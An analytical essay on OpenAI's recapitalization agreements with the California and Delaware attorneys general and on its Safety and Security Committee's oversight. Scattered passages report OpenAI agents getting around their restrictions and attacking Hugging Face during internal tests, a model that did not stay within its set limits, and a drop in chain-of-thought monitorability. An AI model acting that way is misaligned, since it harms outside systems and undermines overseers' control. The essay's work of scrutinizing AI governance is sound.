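A majority of the eight-member board is five directors. Altman is an employee, which leaves seven who could count as independent. Obsolete cited research by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, which say that Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi each run a business that buys from OpenAI or stands to gain from its commercial activity. If those three did not count, the board would have four independent directors, one short of a majority. OpenAI counts all three as independent. A business relationship does not prove that a director's judgment is compromised, since a large share of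 big companies now buy from OpenAI. Still, the agreement has a weakness, because directors whose independence is in doubt help decide whether they qualify.

Paragraph 16 requires the PBC to have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each made up entirely of independent directors. This keeps Altman off the committee that sets his pay. Beyond that, the requirement's value depends on the same test of independence.

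The more serious objection to the design is that most of the same people sit on both boards. Page Hedley of Not For Private Gain argued that the power to hire and fire the PBC's directors means little when those directors hold it themselves. If the PBC's board approved a lobbying campaign that helped profits but harmed the mission, its members would be making a trade-off they are allowed to make as PBC directors. The same people would then have to consider, as nonprofit directors, whether anyone who made it should lose their seat. Even with two nonprofit-only members on a board of nine, a majority for dismissal would need at least three votes from people who also sit on the PBC's board. And because the nonprofit's directors elect their own board, they can keep the overlap for as long as they want.

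Not For Private Gain added that if most directors are loyal to the business, the Class N rights, though meant to protect the charity, mainly protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had noted in February 2025 that companies often use special voting rights to entrench their founders.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best reply. He thought the overlap between the two boards was a real problem but a smaller one than it looks, because the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to the mission and the attorneys general can enforce it. Paragraph 5 restates that duty, which directors owe to the nonprofit, the mission and the public, even if they also sit on the PBC's board. If the nonprofit's directors kept a PBC director who was plainly undermining the mission, Jennings or Bonta could sue them. Under OpenAI's first plan, the nonprofit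 would not have had the power to remove such a director.

Overlap also existed before October 2025, because the nonprofit's directors oversaw the business themselves under the earlier structure. They now have a second duty, to a company with stockholders, which can conflict with their duty to the nonprofit. Separate boards would avoid that conflict, but part-time charity directors with no role in the company would depend on its managers for information. Kolter's right to attend the PBC's meetings and receive its papers shows that a director can get the information without the second duty. The attorneys general could have asked for the same arrangement for a majority of the nonprofit's board.

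Under paragraph 21, the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give annual training to directors who serve on both boards, so that they know their duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests". The training may help a conscientious director keep the two roles apart, but it is a weak safeguard against a director who has already decided to favor one side.

Markov's reply is right about the law, which makes nonprofit control more than a formality. But the duty works in practice only if an attorney general learns what the directors did and why. Directors who hold both roles rarely have to record which one they were acting in, so Not For Private Gain called for the public reports to explain how directors manage the two roles.

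### The mission and the dispute over "safely"

Under paragraph 3, the PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit. That mission is the one "currently codified" in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which will remain the nonprofit's mission "as of the Recapitalization". This sets the wording on the day of the recapitalization but does not expressly bar later changes. The PBC cannot change its mission without the nonprofit's consent and notice to Bonta. No clause requires notice if the nonprofit amends its own mission, but the two missions would then differ, and OpenAI would have to either break its promise to keep them the same or amend the PBC's certificate too, which requires notice.

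In early 2026, critics accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. They cited the nonprofit's Form 990, an annual tax return that asks a charity to describe its mission briefly. The form for 2022 described a goal of building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as quoted in The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. The form for 2024, which OpenAI released in November 2025, omitted "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at the Fletcher School at Tufts University, told Fortune that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety.

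The wording in OpenAI's documents has varied for years:

| Document | Date | "Safe" or "safely" in the statement of the mission? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's amended certificate | April 2020 | No |
| Tax form for 2021 | | No |
| Tax form for 2022 | | Yes |
| Agreement for Aestas, an OpenAI investment company | April 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI's letter to Bonta | May 2025 | No |
| California memorandum, paragraph 3 | October 2025 | No; it refers to the certificate |
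| Tax form for 2024 | Released November 2025 | No |

The certificate binds the nonprofit's assets. *An Open Letter* (Not For Private Gain, 2025), published six months before the recapitalization, quotes a version it dates to 23 April 2020, which gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI used the same wording in its May 2025 letter to Bonta and announced that month that the PBC would have "the same mission".

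OpenAI added the word "safely" to the mission description in its tax filings after 2021 and removed it in the form for 2024, but the mission stated in its certificate did not change. Fortune reported that every earlier filing had included the word, but the 2021 form it quoted did not. Paragraph 3 refers to the certificate, so the revised tax form did not alter what OpenAI had promised Bonta.

OpenAI had also described the mission loosely elsewhere. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) described it to investors as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". Jennings's press release likewise mentions the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. Her office may have been paraphrasing or drawing on another part of the certificate.

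The tax form still matters because the Internal Revenue Service can use the mission statement in it to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption, as noted by Willison (2026), a software developer who compiled the statements from the filings for 2016 to 2024. The 2024 wording, which follows the certificate, also dropped the phrase about financial return. That omission fits Ebrahim's criticism better than the loss of "safely" does, because the recapitalization did give the business a duty to weigh stockholders' returns.

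OpenAI's Charter goes further on safety than the mission statement because it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and help it instead. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". Paragraph 4 of the memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. The PBC's certificate does not include the promise to stop and assist, and Not For Private Gain argued that the promise would bind the company only if it did. A court might see the Charter as evidence of what the mission means, but it would be hard to persuade one to order OpenAI to help a competitor based only on a duty to publish.

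## The Safety and Security Committee and the safety-only duty of directors

The attorneys general obtained stronger terms on safety than on the Charter. Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the California Attorney General's memorandum limit what the PBC's directors may consider when they decide safety and security questions. They also keep the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit and give it a veto over the PBC on those questions. Not For Private Gain considers the limit on directors the most important of the 20 concessions the two offices won.

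### What directors may consider

Delaware gives the directors of a public benefit corporation a lot of freedom to balance profit against the public benefit. Directors meet their duty in balancing the two if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve. Latsonas (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, notes that Delaware's courts have not defined what the balance requires. A board that shortened safety tests to meet a launch date could therefore defend itself by pointing to the stockholders' interests.

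Paragraph 8 removes that defense. It requires the PBC's certificate of incorporation to provide that, on "safety and security issues", directors consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The legal basis is section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which lets a certificate narrow the board's discretion because it puts the board in charge of a corporation's business except where the law or the certificate provides otherwise.

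Not For Private Gain asked in May 2025 for a certificate that put the mission first in every decision, and the provision meets only part of that request.

A stockholder might argue that a certificate of incorporation cannot override the balancing that Delaware's statute requires. OpenAI could answer that section 141(a) allows the provision and that investors bought their stock when the certificate was already on public file. OpenAI probably has the better argument, although the point seems untested.

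It is unclear how much the provision changes in practice, because it rules out some reasons for a decision without requiring the most cautious result. Suppose two more months of testing would cost the PBC $1 billion in sales. The directors would not be allowed to count that as a loss to stockholders. But they could reason that the money would have paid for safety research, or that the delay would help a less careful competitor, because both affect the mission. A director could also sincerely believe that a quick release benefits humanity.

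It also makes the directors' reasons the main evidence of a breach. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, showing that the committee had considered only the mission in important decisions such as releases. The memorandum does not require them. By September 2026 the campaign rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 8 because of the year's safety incidents. Those incidents may show carelessness, but not that a director put stockholders' financial interests ahead of the mission.

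### How the committee got its veto

OpenAI announced in May 2024 that its board had created the committee to make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee then became an independent oversight body that would approve the company's safety framework. Along with the full board, it could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns. It had already reviewed the safety tests of o1, which OpenAI was then releasing.

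The nonprofit's board set out these powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. The memorandum quotes one clause, which covers "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI in developing and deploying models.

Under the recapitalization, the PBC is a separate company with its own board and would not automatically have to obey a committee of the nonprofit. Paragraph 9 solves this with a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The right must be consistent with "current practice prior to the Recapitalization". This should stop OpenAI from using the restructuring to weaken the committee, but outsiders cannot tell how strong the committee was before, since neither the consent nor the contract is public.

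Paragraph 11 is clearer about the committee's power to require measures that reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is below the risk thresholds in the company's own rules. Without the provision on thresholds, managers could argue that the committee had no authority over a model that had passed its tests. The 2024 announcement mentioned only a power to delay releases, which the committee shared with the full board.

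However, paragraph 11 mentions halting a release but not halting training or testing. This matters because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during internal tests in July 2026. The committee could argue that pausing a test is a way of reducing risk and that its mandate covers development. Managers could reply that "up to and including" makes halting a release the strongest step available. The committee's reading fits the agreement's purpose better, but the contract may contain wording that settles the point either way.

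### One release decision, step by step

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Going by the public documents, the decision to release it would work roughly as follows:

1. Employees test the model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, sets a High and a Critical threshold in each area.
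2. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI staff, assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.
3. The company's leaders decide whether they want to release it.
4. They brief the committee on the test results. The committee can ask for more data, which may itself delay the release.
5. The committee allows the release, requires more safeguards or halts it.
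6. If the release goes ahead, the committee receives reports on how the model behaves in use.

The framework is out of date. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework does not mention the PBC or the committee's power to require safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. OpenAI can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks this second framework, which mostly covers models released outside the company and leaves out several promises in the first. The committee is not bound by the thresholds in either document, so it can hold OpenAI to whichever is stricter.

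The Safety and Security Committee had four members in September 2024: Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone (a retired general) and Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony). In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the other four have all stayed, the committee has five members, and three of them (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) also sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules. If a simple majority decides, those three could approve a release over the objections of Kolter and Christiano.

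Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get about the safety and security of AI. This should prevent the directors from discussing a risky release without him, but it does not help if managers don't tell him or the directors about a problem. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, although the memorandum guarantees that position only to the chair.

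If the PBC's board wants to release a model and the committee refuses, releasing it anyway would break the contract. The nonprofit could replace the PBC's directors or ask a court to stop the release. It would have to move quickly, because the PBC's employees operate the computers and could release a model in minutes. The committee can block a release but not order one, so if it approves a model and the PBC's board wants to wait, the PBC can wait.

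Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so an open conflict between the boards is unlikely. A more realistic danger is that those nine would use their votes on the nonprofit's board to weaken the committee. They would have to notify Bonta in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, but paragraph 11 sets no minimum notice period and does not require his consent. Replacing a committee member would probably not count as such a change. The memorandum protects only the chair's position, by requiring that the chair not sit on the PBC's board.

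### Undefined terms and dependence on managers

"Safety and security" is not defined for either the duty in paragraph 8 or the approval right in paragraph 9, and Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The phrase plainly covers testing a model for hacking ability. A contract to supply AI to the Pentagon could also raise safety issues, but OpenAI might treat it as an ordinary sale. The campaign has asked whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract that OpenAI signed in February 2026.

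Paragraph 8 gives a partial answer. The issues it covers include "all actions and decisions" that the committee's members take in that role, so if the committee takes up the Pentagon contract as a safety issue, its members have to judge it by the mission alone. This rule also protects the three members who sit on the PBC's board from a claim that they should have considered profits. But the paragraph doesn't establish whether the PBC has to bring the contract to the committee.

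A broad definition also has drawbacks, because almost any decision at an AI company has some connection to safety, including how many engineers it hires and how fast it builds data centers. If the committee had to approve all of them, a few part-time directors would be running the company. OpenAI has a fair reason to want a boundary, but it could publish the one it uses.

The committee also gets most of its information from the people it oversees. OpenAI's 2024 announcement said company leaders would brief the committee on major releases and that it would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. Most corporate boards work this way. Directors can ask for more information when a briefing seems incomplete, but they are less likely to ask about a problem nobody has mentioned.

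The members' limited time makes this harder. When OpenAI named the committee in 2024, Kolter ran a department at Carnegie Mellon University and D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain, described the committee as four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. Whitmer wanted OpenAI to hire people to run the committee. His campaign thought it unrealistic for part-time directors to exercise such a power over thousands of employees by themselves.

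### Whether OpenAI must staff the committee

The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to staff or resource the committee. Paragraphs 8 to 11 cover the committee's powers, its chair and its place in the nonprofit, but do not mention staff, a budget or outside experts. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment of the agreement's first year, is therefore wrong to claim that the memorandum requires the nonprofit "to properly staff and resource" the committee.

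The provision closest to a staffing requirement is paragraph 13, which requires the PBC to provide free services to the nonprofit. The nonprofit could use these to obtain engineers for the committee, but nothing obliges it to ask for help or to assign that help to the committee. The report card's linked source on staffing is Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement, which recommended full-time staff as a sign of good faith, not as a requirement.

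In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13, because it found no public evidence of anyone employed to help the nonprofit oversee the PBC. The PBC broke its promise only if the nonprofit asked for staff and the PBC refused, and outsiders don't know whether that happened.

The critics would do better to rely on paragraph 5, under which the directors owe the nonprofit a duty of care. An attorney general could argue that directors who hold a veto over dangerous technology, and who know they lack the time to use it properly, must get help. Delaware's courts give directors wide latitude in organizing their work, so the case would be hard to win without evidence that the committee had missed something important.

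The nonprofit's view of its own role partly supports the critics. Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said it did not. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, and it makes sense to keep researchers where the models are. But the nonprofit has kept its veto because the PBC might not always ensure safety. Kolter confirmed at the same trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, and the hires it has announced work on grants and general operations.

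Christiano brings technical expertise that the committee might otherwise need staff to provide. But he is only one director, and the announcement of his appointment leaves open how much time he will give OpenAI.

### What the committee did in 2026

The best public evidence of what the committee has done is Kolter's testimony of May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", that the committee's requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

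The two model delays Kolter described partly answer Weissman's complaint, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025, that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. But Kolter did not identify the models or say how long they were delayed, and the committee may have requested the delays before the recapitalization. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked the company to give up very much.

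For the events that followed, the public record shows much more about management than about the committee:

| Event in 2026 | What management did | What is known of the committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the July attack | Kept an evaluation running despite suspicious activity, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July after a patch | Not known whether anyone told it about the earlier problems |
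| Investigation of the attack | Published a technical report in August | OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation |
| Training of GPT-6 Astra | Paused some work in August and restarted its largest training run on 28 August | No published decision |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Rated it Critical for cyber on 1 September and began a limited release two days later | No published decision |
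| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved the release planned for October | No published decision |

The committee may have played a large part in all of these. OpenAI does not publish the committee's minutes, and a company has good reasons not to describe security weaknesses while it is fixing them. But OpenAI could give the date and outcome of a decision without revealing how to attack its systems.

The most serious gap in the available information concerns the tests before the attack. If managers did not tell the committee that agents had been getting around their restrictions, the committee could not have acted, and the fault lies in how information reaches it. If managers did tell the committee, it has to explain why the tests continued.

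Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber, tested the committee in a different way. The Preparedness Framework has no safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had intended to write them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI gave Astra the rating without updating the framework, and complained that the company was improvising. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards, revise the framework and slow training in the meantime. Axios reported that OpenAI also limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

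There was no written standard for a Critical model, so the committee had to judge for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. The power in paragraph 11 is best suited to this situation, because the committee can intervene even if no threshold has been broken. This decision would also be the most useful one for OpenAI to explain in public.

The committee could reasonably treat a second issue with Astra as its own. Researchers can often catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought monitoring. Not For Private Gain relayed a rumor that Astra used a technique that made the model cheaper and smarter but harder to monitor. A letter by three former OpenAI employees, discussed below, partly supports this. It mentions a drop in monitorability in "Astra-class models" but does not confirm that the rumored technique caused it.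 Paragraph 8 would forbid the directors from accepting less monitoring in return for a cheaper model if they did so for the stockholders' benefit.

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. This shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned release for safety reasons. The available evidence does not establish that the committee was responsible, because managers could have made the same decision on their own.

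In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thought the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet apply that test to his own committee.

### Changes to the safety teams

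The committee relies on OpenAI's safety staff for much of what it knows, and those teams changed a good deal in 2026. The company's head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the attack. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

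Both accounts describe senior staff who each handle one kind of risk, and they disagree mainly about whether this still amounts to a team. Constantin objected that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. Jain presumably has one, but a committee that depends on one executive for its overview has fewer ways to notice if that overview is wrong.

The *OpenAI Report Card* makes the changes look worse than the evidence supports. It says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but also says this took roughly two years, which is twice as long as the PBC has existed. Two of the four, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024. The *Report Card* also says the Preparedness team ended just before the Hugging Face attack, but the Financial Times dated this to the end of July, after the attack, so the reorganization cannot have caused OpenAI to miss the warning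 signs.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who wrote to the committee about their dismissal. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story about less monitorable models and said they had worked with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a research organization that investigated the July attack. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable, and said he had discussed it with board members and senior executives. The three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns, and asked OpenAI to give outside auditors the access that Altman had promised in September.

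OpenAI responded that the dismissals were unrelated to the concerns the three had raised, and that it agreed with them about keeping advanced models monitorable, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, a Greek article based on CNBC's reporting. The public evidence does not show why the three were dismissed.

The committee has the authority to review OpenAI's "safety and security processes", which include rules about what safety researchers may tell outside evaluators, although hiring and firing are normally up to management. These rules also matter to the committee because employees who speak freely are one of its few sources of information besides the company's leaders. The committee is not known to have replied publicly to the letter.

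## Enforcement terms and the first year of compliance

If OpenAI breaks a commitment and its own directors do nothing, an attorney general has to find out and go to court. Paragraphs 17 to 28 of the California Attorney General's memorandum give Bonta regular information about OpenAI and a court in which to sue, but they don't let him approve or forbid anything. In the first year, OpenAI met some of the commitments that outsiders could check, but most of the evidence about the rest is private.

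### What OpenAI must tell the state

Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to demonstrate its progress toward the mission in "fully public reports" at least once a year. Delaware's statute requires only a statement to stockholders every two years, so the paragraph gives the public something it would not otherwise get. Ebrahim (2026) writes that public benefit corporations must publish annual reports whose contents their boards decide, which overstates the duty for a Delaware company. Paragraph 17 doesn't list what a report must contain or require an outside audit. A report that described many medical discoveries but left out the Hugging Face attack might satisfy its wording.

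Under paragraph 18, members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. These terms require only availability, so OpenAI does not breach them if Bonta's office never asks for a meeting. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations".

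Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- a charter amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Bonta may hire experts to review these four changes, and paragraph 20 requires the nonprofit, rather than the PBC, to reimburse the reasonable cost. That cost would be tiny compared with the nonprofit's stake. The clause covers only these changes, so Bonta could not use it to have engineers examine an accident.

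In November 2025 the Not For Private Gain campaign thought these terms might increase supervision, even though the nonprofit now controls less of the business. The attorneys general could always have examined OpenAI, but nothing had required regular contact. Whether the campaign is right depends on whether the offices use the meetings, which outsiders cannot see.

### What happens if OpenAI breaks a term

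The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes under the memorandum. Both sides must agree to end it, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own. But a future attorney general could agree to release OpenAI without asking a judge or telling the public.

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, but a fine that OpenAI could easily afford would do little to deter one. A more serious weakness is that no judge entered the memorandum as a court order. When a company settles a lawsuit through a consent judgment, a later breach can be contempt of court. Under the memorandum, Bonta would have to file a new lawsuit, prove the breach and win an order before he could threaten OpenAI with contempt. He would also struggle to claim money, since the harm from an unpublished report is hard to value.

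No independent monitor works inside OpenAI, so Bonta's staff rely on what the company tells them and what they can subpoena. Bonta also has no veto, because no paragraph obliges OpenAI to accept his view, although paragraph 20 mentions the cost of "making the determination", which suggests that he decides something at the end of the 21 days.

Paragraph 23 limits rights under the memorandum to its parties, Bonta and the nonprofit, so outsiders such as EyesOnOpenAI can complain about a breach but cannot sue over it. The PBC is not a party either, although many of the terms describe what it will do. If the PBC failed to publish a report, Bonta would probably have to sue the nonprofit and ask the judge to make it use its power over the PBC's board, which would work only while the nonprofit had that power.

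Bonta kept all his other powers. In paragraph 28 he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", and so far he has publicly relied on those rights rather than the memorandum. The California Department of Justice announced a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents at the start of October 2026. The lawsuit he filed in November alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, CBS News reported.

### Promises or representations

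In the memorandum, all 28 numbered paragraphs follow the heading "Representations" and, directly below it, the words "It is therefore agreed". The heading suggests that the paragraphs are statements one side made to persuade the other to agree. If such a statement was false, the other side may be able to get out of the deal. The word "agreed" suggests that the paragraphs are promises about future conduct, which a court can order someone to keep.

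Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI refuses to hold any more quarterly meetings. If paragraph 18 is a promise, Bonta's office can ask a judge to enforce it. If it is only a representation, OpenAI could say that it described its plans honestly in 2025 and has since changed them. Three years after the recapitalization closed, the office might then be left arguing that its non-objection no longer holds.

OpenAI could point to the heading and to paragraph 28, where it asserts that the representations are "true and accurate in all material respects". The introduction also says they will be implemented "as part of the Recapitalization", which OpenAI could read as describing the closing.

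Bonta has the better argument. Annual reports and quarterly meetings have to happen after the closing, and paragraph 25 calls the contents "terms and conditions agreed upon". Requiring both sides' consent to end the document would also make little sense if it imposed no obligations. A judge would probably enforce the paragraphs that say what OpenAI "will" do. Paragraph 8 is harder to enforce because it says that the PBC's certificate "contains" the safety-only duty, a statement that was true at closing even if the PBC later removes the duty.

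Unlike in California, Jennings issued Delaware's Statement of No Objection on her own, which makes it harder to treat as a contract. Most clearly, she could use a breach of its conditions as grounds for withdrawing her non-objection. She could also argue that OpenAI accepted the benefit of the Statement and so cannot disown the commitments in it. Some of those commitments bind the PBC anyway because they are in its certificate, and Jennings can still sue the nonprofit's directors under the Kirby rules. Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI cannot disregard the terms "without risking legal action", which is true in both states, though Jennings might have more to prove than California's attorney general.

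In April 2026, OpenAI sent both offices a letter asking them to investigate Musk. According to NDTV Profit, Jason Kwon warned in the letter that Musk's lawsuit could undermine what the two states had negotiated. He wrote that the lawsuit would decide whether the industry had room for a company bound by "the mission and structure outlined in the October agreements". Jennings could quote that letter if OpenAI ever claimed that it had no agreement with Delaware.

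The agreements gave OpenAI no legal defense against Musk, because paragraph 23 says the memorandum does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation. Bonta's spokesperson said his office was reviewing Kwon's letter, and Jennings's office did not immediately comment. Neither office is known to have acted on the letter before Musk lost in May.

### An example: giving up the Class N stock

Suppose in March 2027 the nonprofit's board uses its right under paragraph 2 to give up the Class N stock, because investors in a public offering want to elect the PBC's directors themselves.

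A judge would probably agree with Bonta that notice is due, because giving three weeks' notice would be a small burden on OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers might argue that paragraph 19 applies only when the nonprofit is "consenting to" a change, and that here it would be acting on its own initiative. Bonta could reply that giving up the power to choose the whole board is a change of control, whoever proposes it. The PBC would also need a new way to elect directors, which would probably require a charter amendment of the kind paragraph 19 covers.

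The process would then run roughly as follows:

1. The notice reaches Bonta's office at 6 p.m. on Friday, 5 March. Because it arrives after 5 p.m., it counts as filed on Monday, 8 March, and the nonprofit must wait until 29 March. If it leaves out a material fact, such as what the investors demanded, the 21 days have not started.
2. Bonta's office asks for documents and hires experts at the nonprofit's expense. It can also question directors under oath, using its powers under the Supervision Act.
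3. If the office objects, it can try to persuade the board. If that fails, it has to ask a judge for a temporary order before 29 March.
4. If the office does nothing, the nonprofit can go ahead. The memorandum doesn't treat silence as approval, so the office could still sue later.

If the nonprofit had given no notice, Bonta's office would have a simple case, and a judge could block the surrender of control until the 21-day notice period had passed. With proper notice, the office would have to show under the Kirby rules that giving up control threatened the charity's purpose. The directors might answer that the offering would raise money for safety research. A judge who agreed with the office could forbid the surrender.

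Reversing it afterwards would be much harder. The office would probably have to sue the PBC as well and ask the court to make it reissue the stock, and investors who had bought shares in the meantime would object.

The surrender would also end the nonprofit's approval rights in paragraph 7. The PBC could then change its certificate without the nonprofit's approval, and Bonta's office might get no notice because paragraph 19 applies only when the nonprofit consents to something. The Safety and Security Committee's approval right would survive, since it comes from a separate contract.

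### The first year's record

Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, shortly before Christiano joined the nonprofit's board. The table updates that review's findings on the commitments about the boards, reporting and contact with the state.

| Commitment (California paragraph) | Evidence by mid-November 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in California (1) | OpenAI is still based in San Francisco | Met |
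| Second nonprofit-only director (14) | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 | Met in substance; the wording leaves room for dispute |
| Majority of independent PBC directors (15) | Only Altman is an employee, but several others have business ties to OpenAI | Disputed |
| Conflict rules and three independent committees (16) | No public list of committee members; the conflict policy's details are private | Unknown |
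| Annual public report (17) | None by September; no later report known | Apparently overdue |
| Regular meetings (18) | No public dates or agendas | Unknown |
| Notice of major changes (19) | No known event that required notice | No known breach |
| Training for directors on both boards (21) | No public confirmation | Unknown |

The missing report is the easiest failure to identify. Counting from the recapitalization, the first one was due by 28 October 2026. OpenAI could say it cannot report on a full year until the year is over, which would excuse a delay of weeks but not of many months. Not For Private Gain wants the report to include figures for the committee's resources, and wants to know whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

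There are only indirect signs of how the meetings have gone. Mediafax reported that the state sent OpenAI a message about product safety in February 2026, but this doesn't show that the required meetings took place. By November the two sides disagreed about how much OpenAI was sharing. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged "constructively" with his office. If the complaint is accurate, the regular meetings had not given Bonta the information he needed.

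Not For Private Gain found no amendments to the PBC's charter and no event that would have required notice, but it raised one case that the notice rule might miss. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the federal government a 5% stake in themselves, but has not said whether its own contribution would come from new shares or existing ones, including the nonprofit's. At the $1.25 trillion valuation of November 2026, 5% of OpenAI is worth $62.5 billion, or about a fifth of the nonprofit's stake. The nonprofit could transfer that much ordinary stock without triggering paragraph 19, because the transfer would not affect its Class N rights, though its directors would still have to explain how the gift served the mission.

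The campaign had a similar worry about a smaller project, RAISE US, a charity that helps workers adapt to AI. The nonprofit became a founding partner in June, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses. If the PBC would otherwise have paid, the nonprofit was saving its subsidiary money. This would be hard to call a breach, though, because the project still fits the nonprofit's purpose.

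### The new directors

The nonprofit's board grew from nine members to eleven in the year after the recapitalization. The number of members who do not sit on the PBC's board rose from one to two.

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), an Italian news report. As a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, he can hear its discussions without owing a duty to its stockholders. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

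On a literal reading of paragraph 14, his appointment does not count, because he was not a director when Bonta's office signed the memorandum. OpenAI could argue that he was a current director when the deadline arrived. A judge would probably accept that, because the term is meant to ensure that a second member of the nonprofit's board has no duties to the PBC.

David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two finance executives who joined both boards in July, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. Not For Private Gain says that a majority of directors now have business ties or other interests that could affect their judgment. If every such tie disqualified a director, at most four of the PBC's nine directors would be independent, but paragraph 15 requires five. The PBC's board decides which ties count, and it could settle much of the argument by publishing its reasons for each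 director.

### EyesOnOpenAI's report card

EyesOnOpenAI published its own assessment in October 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card* is an advocate's document, and its claims about governance vary in accuracy.

It correctly says that the two boards overlap almost entirely. It is less fair to say that the nonprofit added Christiano "at the last minute", because he joined seven weeks before the deadline. It also suggests that OpenAI appointed him for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with the board having just learned that it needed more expertise.

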